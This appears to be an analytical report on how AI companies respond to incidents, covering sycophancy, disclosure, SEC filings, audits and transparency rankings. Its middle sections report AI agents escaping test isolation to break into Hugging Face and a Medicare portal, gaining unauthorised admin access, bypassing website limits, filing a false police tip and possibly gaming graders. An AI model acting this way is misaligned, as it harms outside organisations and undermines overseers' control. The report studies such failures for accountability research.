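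Most of that money probably had nothing to do with Grok. A court had ordered Twitter, now X, to pay $172 million in damages and interest over a video-sharing patent, and the EU had fined X €120 million (roughly $140 million). If SpaceX set aside the full amount for both, the two would make up nearly 60% of the total. The first lawsuit over Grok images named in the filing dates from 23 January 2026, after that year had ended.

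The accrual for probable litigation losses then fell by $131 million, to $399 million at the end of March. By then, two groups of women and girls and the city of Baltimore had sued over Grok. The drop is close to the size of the EU fine, which X had also paid by then. SpaceX reported $354 million in August (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists sexualised deepfakes from Grok as one of several kinds of dispute in that filing.

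A company has to set money aside only when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The falling total suggests that SpaceX had reserved little or nothing for the image cases, but it does not show that the company expects to win them. The possible cost varies widely. As an illustration, damages of $1,000 for each of 3 million images would come to $3 billion, more than eight times the total SpaceX had set aside in August.

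Even the whole $399 million reserve for lawsuits is small for SpaceX. Its AI division spent $7.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the first three months of 2026, or about $86 million a day, so the reserve would have paid for less than five days of that spending.

### Why xAI had less to lose than Google

Musk's control of SpaceX is one explanation. His special shares carry ten votes each and let him choose a majority of the board, so other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot replace him. The company is also exempt from some stock exchange rules on independent directors. Musk could receive 1 billion more shares if SpaceX reached a series of market values, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and established a colony of a million people on Mars. Neither condition rewards him for preventing harm. But he owns enough of the company to lose a great deal of money if its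 share price falls.

Control alone cannot explain the difference, because Page and Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. The difference comes more from what the two companies sell. Google earns most of its money from advertisers, who pay to reach people who rely on its search results. A chatbot that invents facts or produces historically inaccurate images casts doubt on Google's main product, even if few people use the chatbot.

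xAI had made a different promise. Musk presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considered too left-leaning and too restricted. A customer who chose Grok because it refuses less has not necessarily been let down when it offends other people. Stricter filters could disappoint that customer more than a scandal would. The pause that repaired Google's reputation might therefore have damaged xAI's with its own users. This explanation has limits, since hardly anyone chose Grok to hear about South Africa in a reply about baseball.

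xAI also has its own way of reaching users. Because X promotes Grok, the chatbot does not depend on partners who might drop it after a scandal. Most developers have to win space on other companies' phones, browsers or office software. The advantage has been shrinking, because by 2026 more than half of Grok's users did not use X.

The merger with SpaceX protects xAI further. In the first quarter of 2026, the division that includes the satellite internet service Starlink made an operating profit of $1.2 billion, which helped pay for the AI division's losses. Rural customers who have no other fast internet connection are unlikely to cancel Starlink because of Grok's images.

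But the merger also gives governments more to threaten. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, although SpaceX did not own X at the time. SpaceX warns in its filing that this could happen again. It now owns X, xAI and Starlink, and about a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from the US government, so a hostile government could damage SpaceX far more than it could have damaged xAI alone.

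## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed afterwards

Twice in 2025, OpenAI reversed a change to ChatGPT within days because users complained. In April, users objected to excessive flattery, and in August they demanded the return of a model that safety critics still considered too flattering.

### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The new version agreed with people too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

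User approval helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that people give ChatGPT's answers. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the votes weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The few users who tried the update before its release liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

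On 2 May, OpenAI promised to block future launches over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even if test scores looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. These promises covered later models, so they would be a lasting change if OpenAI kept them.

On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the option to use older models. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some cancelled their subscriptions. By 11 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Sam Altman had promised a warmer tone and higher usage limits (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*) and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings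 GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). His promise suggests that users had received little notice this time, three months after OpenAI had promised to communicate better.

Critics thought GPT-4o was still dangerous after the April withdrawal. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the model appears to have been a major driver of delusions and suicides among users. Its author describes it as an angry afternoon's work, so it is better evidence of critics' views than of the model's effects.

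Not everyone who protested in August wanted flattery; some may have relied on GPT-4o for a particular task or resented its sudden removal. OpenAI also did not bring back the extremely flattering April version. Still, the protest penalised the company for replacing a model that critics wanted gone. Customers notice a chatbot's warmth in every conversation but rarely see how safe it is. The people whom flattery harms most may also enjoy it most, which would make them unlikely to leave because of it.

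### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around their isolation controls during internal tests of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two missed chances to prevent the incident. One of the company's teams had seen signs of similar behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

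OpenAI's customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The gap was partly deliberate, because testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. But OpenAI could have monitored the models without undermining the test, because monitoring would not have changed their abilities.

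As in April 2025, people inside OpenAI had noticed something wrong, but the work went ahead. The promises of May 2025 could not have helped much, because they covered product launches, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was only for internal research.

OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training on the models it planned to release and moving staff to security and safety work. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that training of the next model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger training run remained on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These rules will also cover future models, so they look more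 like lasting changes than one-time fixes.

The models also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company had reason to act even without bad publicity.

### The wiki and the list of 19 cases

Embarrassment had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. On 4 September, outside researchers published a report on posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE. MacDonald (2026) noted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that Reuters had reported the story that week. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

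OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, with six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had made the commitment in response to the wiki incident, and that it called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case.

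By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, ranging from made-up information to unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. But the latest case was from 6 October, so the company published it within about ten days. If OpenAI keeps up that pace, the framework will have changed its practice, but one case is not enough to judge by.

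OpenAI says it now blocks models from the live internet during training and testing, and monitors all its tests and all training of the kind involved in the July break-in. It has also improved the automated graders that score its models' work. Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks such graders may have rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would have made the models more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, better graders matter more than tighter isolation, because they change what the models learn to do.

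The public list is far from a full count of the organisations affected. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But one case can affect many organisations, so the two numbers don't show how many cases OpenAI left out.

### The Medicare breach

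On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the news took to get out (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)):

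- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had written up the case. It had found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tips from the public about security flaws, and staff did not see the message for about a day and a half.
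- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office.
- On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations.

One break-in among billions of runs is hard to find, but that does not excuse OpenAI's delay in the 29 days after it found the breach. On 26 August, during those 29 days, it published an account of the Hugging Face incident that did not mention Medicare. It had good reason not to publicise a security hole that was still open, but it could have told the agency. The government was partly responsible for the last two weeks of delay, because officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

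Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised on 29 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, while Altman stayed away (Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised again and promised to report incidents immediately. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, objected that OpenAI had offered this only after the event, when a parliament asked.

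The Australian government responded by planning new laws. Within days of Albanese's announcement, it was considering mandatory reporting and closer scrutiny of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier developers operating in Australia. Developers would have to quickly report incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to the government or face financial penalties, which it has not yet specified (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

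The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to make it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

This response was far stronger than one would expect from the harm alone. A government is an unusual third party because it can write laws and decide whether a developer may build data centres. But the planned rules would bind OpenAI's competitors too. It isn't clear that the breach violated any existing Australian law. OpenAI promised immediate reporting before it had any legal duty to do so, but after the government had said such a duty was likely, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to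 reputational damage or to the expected law.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic said the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July resulted from a configuration mistake that had connected its models to the internet, although the testers had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic later found another case, which had happened in January and became public about eight months later, on 9 September.

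A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour. Claude models had sent forms they should not have and worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It told the White House and each agency involved but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request.

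One of the organisations was the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, according to the October 2026 Fortune article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This goes further than repairing one faulty test, but it may not last. Agents do much of their work on the internet, so tests without it are less like ordinary use, which will give Anthropic a reason to restore access.

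| Incident (2026) | Time until it became public | Who disclosed it first | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | Training pause, wider monitoring |
| Posts on a German wiki | Not disclosed by OpenAI until others reported it | Outside researchers and Reuters | Framework for disclosure |
| Medicare breach, June | About 14 weeks | Australia's prime minister | Promise of immediate reporting |
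| Claude's entry into a real system, January | About 8 months | Anthropic | Wider search of old transcripts |
| False tip to police, July | 10–14 weeks | Anthropic | No live internet in internal evaluations |

Outsiders first revealed all three OpenAI incidents in the table, while Anthropic announced both of its own. This contrast exaggerates the difference between the companies. OpenAI itself published most of its 19 cases, which drew less attention, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident that occurred during its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic was also no quicker than OpenAI at finding old cases.

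### Outside evaluators and a delayed training run

In the autumn both companies let outsiders look more closely at their work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

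OpenAI's agreements are plausibly linked to the Hugging Face break-in, which METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had investigated. The two groups published their own report on it in August. At Anthropic, the influence ran partly the other way, because preparing material for METR had brought the January case to light.

Politics may better explain the timing. Reuters reported in December that both companies were among the six that had agreed, in an accord with the White House dated 29 September, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They would soon have needed outside reviewers even if no agent had misbehaved.

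Anthropic's largest sacrifice, a delay to its next model, has the weakest link to an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the model's main training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, but this is hard to check, since a chief executive might not want to admit that one had forced it. The security and alignment work also addresses weaknesses that the year's incidents had exposed.

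Even if Amodei is right, the delay could be a response to the threat of an incident. That would count as discipline if he feared losing customers or investors, but as conviction if he feared the harm itself. He could have feared both, and competition for staff could also have encouraged the delay, because researchers who care about safety can move to a rival.

Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid surprises and disclose known problems. New shareholders might dislike a costly delay but could do little about it, because the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to a Fortune report on the filing. Musk's control of SpaceX lets him ignore a scandal, and similar control could let Anthropic's founders put safety ahead of profit.

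The delay may achieve little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Whether candour pays

When a developer reports its own failures, it may look worse than a rival that hides them. A simple model shows when a company interested only in money would report one. Let D be the damage to its business if it reports the incident, C the larger damage if someone else exposes the incident after the company has kept quiet, and q the chance of exposure. The company reports if

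D < q × C

If reporting costs $20 million (D) and exposure costs $60 million (C), the company reports only when the chance of exposure is more than one in three. A harsher reaction to honest reports raises D and makes silence more attractive, while a harsher reaction to late reports or hidden incidents raises C and encourages reporting.

The public complaints of 2026 were mostly useful, because a manager who followed them would learn to report incidents sooner. Albanese and the Philadelphia police both criticised how long they had waited to be told, and the wiki story embarrassed OpenAI partly because the company had said nothing.

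But a company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, it would have had only three break-ins to report. TechSpot wrote in its headline on the 100 notifications that OpenAI's "rogue AI problem grows". Some of that growth came from OpenAI's search through old records, so readers could easily have mistaken better detection for worse behaviour.

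Customers can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing is hiding incidents, has never searched for them or has searched and found none, so they can't safely assume the worst. If they did, publishing nothing would hurt a developer more than a moderately bad report, and all but the worst companies would disclose. OpenAI noted that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures, so even two published lists may not be comparable.

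Some evidence suggests that candour earns goodwill. After OpenAI apologised, Albanese said the company had been "very constructive and open" since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). That was less than a week after he criticised its delay. The goodwill did not bring the company much leniency, since he announced the new regulator six weeks later.

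*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the internal use of a model and explaining the reasons in detail. It also used that explanation to argue that the company's models were fundamentally misaligned. Customers choosing a product may care more about the models than about OpenAI's conduct.

OpenAI has also disclosed things that outsiders were unlikely to find. At least three of its first six cases happened inside its own training systems, where q would have been close to zero unless an employee talked, so fear of exposure is a poor explanation for those reports. OpenAI may have disclosed them because it believed in doing so, or because it hoped that candour about small failures would repair the damage from the wiki story. Admitting them also risked little harm to its reputation, because none of the six seemed as serious as the Hugging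 Face break-in.

Evaluators who work inside a company raise q, because they may find what managers would prefer not to publish. Mandatory reporting raises C by adding a legal penalty for silence. It could also lower D if the reports became public, since an honest developer's failures would appear beside those of its rivals. But Australia's plan would require companies to notify the government, so customers might learn little from it, as with California's law.

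## Comparisons across many companies: filings, audits and rankings

Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic attract unusual attention, so their responses to incidents may not be typical. Researchers have looked for wider patterns in what companies tell investors, in retests of products after a public audit and in rankings of developers.

### What companies tell investors

A company listed in the United States must describe its material risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell the company's shares. If harm to the public reliably led to lost sales, fines or lawsuits for a company, its managers would have to warn investors about that harm. The filings are therefore indirect evidence of which harms managers expect to cost the company money.

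Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used a language model to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had made filings both before and after, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. They also checked whether the company disclosed that type of risk in its next filing or reported the specific incident.

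| Category | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

When the researchers checked a sample of these matches, they found that almost half of the valid ones rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Investors could therefore probably have anticipated a smaller share of incidents from the filings than the share labelled "covered".

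Incidents rarely changed what companies wrote in their filings. After incidents of a type they had not warned about, companies added that type of risk only 9% of the time. Where they had already warned about that type, 45% of the relevant passages stayed the same, and 44% changed without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1%) led to a revision that referred specifically to the technology, product or harm involved. In one of these, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash.

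Companies warn about more kinds of AI risk than they used to. The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This suggests that they were responding more to the general rise of AI than to their own failures.

### Whose harm reaches the filings

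Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems). They did so for only 4 of 169 incidents (2%) that harmed society more broadly, by damaging public information or democratic processes or by concentrating power.

Chance does not explain this gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, earlier warnings covered 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned in advance of the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and none.

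The pattern resembles that for fraud and pollution, where harm to counterparties costs a company more than harm to third parties. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using a service. When an AI system degrades public debate, no particular person has a claim. Discrimination and privacy incidents fall in between, with companies disclosing the risk in fewer than half of them.

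Fraud also fits this pattern. Companies missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

Even when companies did warn investors, they often described only the harm to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category covering AI safety, failures and limitations, the matching passages named only the company as a victim, for instance through fines or lost revenue.

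However, the researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so the study does not show that harms to society cost companies nothing. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing or too little to matter to investors, or the company may have paid for it without saying so. Amazon had warned in advance of the relevant risk for only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, although their incidents included failures that hurt their own workers and users.

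The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares. Only one listed company, Alphabet, had more incidents in the databases than OpenAI. AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an incident could matter more to their investors than to Amazon's or Apple's.

### Incidents that investors could identify

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, set a stricter test. They looked for the incident itself in the company's filings over the following 12 months, and did not count a general warning as disclosure. Their sample contains 307 incidents at 21 companies:

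- For 4 incidents (1.3%), the company described the event specifically enough to identify it.
- For 3 (1.0%), it reported a lawsuit or another legal consequence without describing the event in that detail.
- For 278 (90.6%), it only discussed the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm in general terms. In 84 of these cases, the general language matched both.
- For 22 (7.2%), the researchers found nothing related.

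Most of the seven incidents in the first two groups had a visible financial effect or a formal legal consequence. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Severity alone had no detectable effect on disclosure. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least serious ones, but with so few disclosures the study would probably have missed even a threefold difference.

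Company size seems to matter more. The five companies with the most incidents (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon) disclosed 3 of 254 incidents, or 1.2%, while the other sixteen disclosed 4 of 53, or 7.5%. Seven disclosures are too few for a firm conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if the same loss matters less to a larger company.

Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search press releases or company blogs, where some of these companies may have been more open.

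General warnings may protect a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk when they first read about it, in which case part of the fall in the share price came before the incident.

Company size may also explain some of the effect. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in Allmendinger's sample, and Song and colleagues found that large companies lose a smaller share of their value after AI failures. But if a warning does reduce the loss in value, a manager can limit the loss from the next incident by adding a sentence to the annual report, which is much cheaper than preventing the incident.

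More specific disclosure can change conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues point to American mines, where injuries fell after the law required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. Investors can compare mines' safety records, but they can do little with a general statement that AI may produce harmful results.

### Naming the companies with the worst results

An audit from before the chatbot era gives some of the best evidence that public embarrassment can improve an AI product. In the study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly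 in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the software's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Overall error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
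| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so within about 190 days. Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so it very probably influenced them. Few AI incidents show such a direct link between bad publicity and a better product.

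The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had run the test on their software in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Buolamwini was also evaluating the effect of an audit that she had led. Still, Microsoft and Megvii each closed about 90% of their gap in 15 months, which would be very unlikely if the audit had no effect.

It is less certain that the improvement extended beyond the test. The companies did not have the researchers' set of photographs, but the published paper explained how to build a similar one, so they could have tuned their software to that kind of picture. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%, which made the product look much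 more accurate than it was for an ordinary user.

Related problems persisted across the industry. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This was a single round of tests, so it does not show whether any company had improved since the audit.

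As a side effect of the audit, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from the photo site Flickr to improve its data. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this use.

The companies also made changes beyond their software. In 2018 Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI ethics and IBM published principles on trust and transparency, though neither step proves that their later products were better. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These were larger sacrifices, but they came during mass protests over racial equality, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

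Conditions in this market made it easier for reputational damage to discipline companies. The audit summarised each company's fault in a few numbers and presented them alongside its rivals' results. The customers were software developers who could switch to a similar service. Correcting the fault also improved the products, as the named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A frontier developer has less reason to act when a fix makes its model less useful or less popular, as stricter image filters might have done for Grok.

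### Ranking developers by what they publish

The closest equivalent for today's developers is a yearly ranking that began in 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and handling of misuse. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

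Every frontier developer in both of the last two editions scored lower in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first place to last and OpenAI from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. xAI received its first score, 14, tying with the image developer Midjourney for the lowest.

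Part of the decline comes from stricter criteria. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the organisers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. A company could therefore lose points without publishing any less. The group of companies also changed, which affects the average.

But a harder test does not explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model.

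The earlier rise from 37 to 58 shows that a ranking can lead companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the organisers asked companies to report on themselves, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some also created internal procedures for preparing these reports. All eight companies that appeared in both editions improved.

Much of this improvement was in disclosure. Several companies earned points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data, which told the public something new but required no change in how they built their models. Disclosure has some value, since customers need information to choose a careful developer. But by the next edition, the gains at Meta, Google and OpenAI had entirely or mostly disappeared, or were at least too small to survive a stricter test.

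Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies that did not write reports, including Anthropic and xAI.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Those businesses may ask for detailed disclosures before they sign a contract, though Amazon also focuses on business customers and scored much lower.

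A very low score does not seem to have hurt xAI. The company announced its $20 billion funding round weeks after the index came out, although investors had probably committed most of the money earlier.

A high score also does not mean that a company's models are safe, because a developer could fully describe a dangerous model and still rank near the top. A developer earns the same single point for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing its tests of the model's risks.

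### How often companies withdraw a product

Most of the public chatbot failures that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed led to no operational change, and only 12% ended in a complete shutdown. About a fifth of the incidents that damaged a reputation had severe consequences, and in those cases the company often took the system offline. Examples include the chatbots of the parcel firm DPD and a Chevrolet dealership, and Microsoft's Tay, which produced abusive posts in 2016. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases, including the Bard error.

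Some companies may have done nothing because they had no easy fix. Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems on the recorded conversations and found a significant gap in the protection the systems offered.

Withdrawing a chatbot is also much easier for a company that only uses it than for one that sells it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an error that cost the airline just $482 in refunds, plus legal costs. An airline can answer customers in other ways and keep selling tickets, but OpenAI would lose much of its business if it withdrew ChatGPT. The 12% figure therefore probably overstates how often a frontier developer would shut down its main product.

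In a larger study of responses, Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found a response in 6,893. To sort the responses, they started with a list of safety measures that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from published frameworks. The list did not cover many of the responses, so they added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial remedies, and denial. These and two smaller additions account for 40% of the labels they assigned.

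The study does not give a rate of withdrawal, because it groups withdrawals with milder steps such as disabling one feature. It also counts actions by courts and regulators, not only those by companies. Because it relies on what journalists knew when they wrote, it favours quick reactions over lasting changes. In one example, about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the language model listed YouTube's apology as a mitigation measure alongside its removal of more than 50 channels.

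All these catalogues depend heavily on the press, which covers famous companies more. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. If a famous developer and an obscure one each had 100 similar failures, and journalists reported 40 of the first company's and 4 of the second's, the famous developer would appear ten times as dangerous.

The same bias affects the figures on how companies respond. A famous company faces more questions from reporters and has more reason to announce a fix, so the catalogues may overstate how often an ordinary failure leads to a response. They may also omit some of the most careful companies, because a fault that a developer quietly repairs before journalists hear of it never enters the catalogue.
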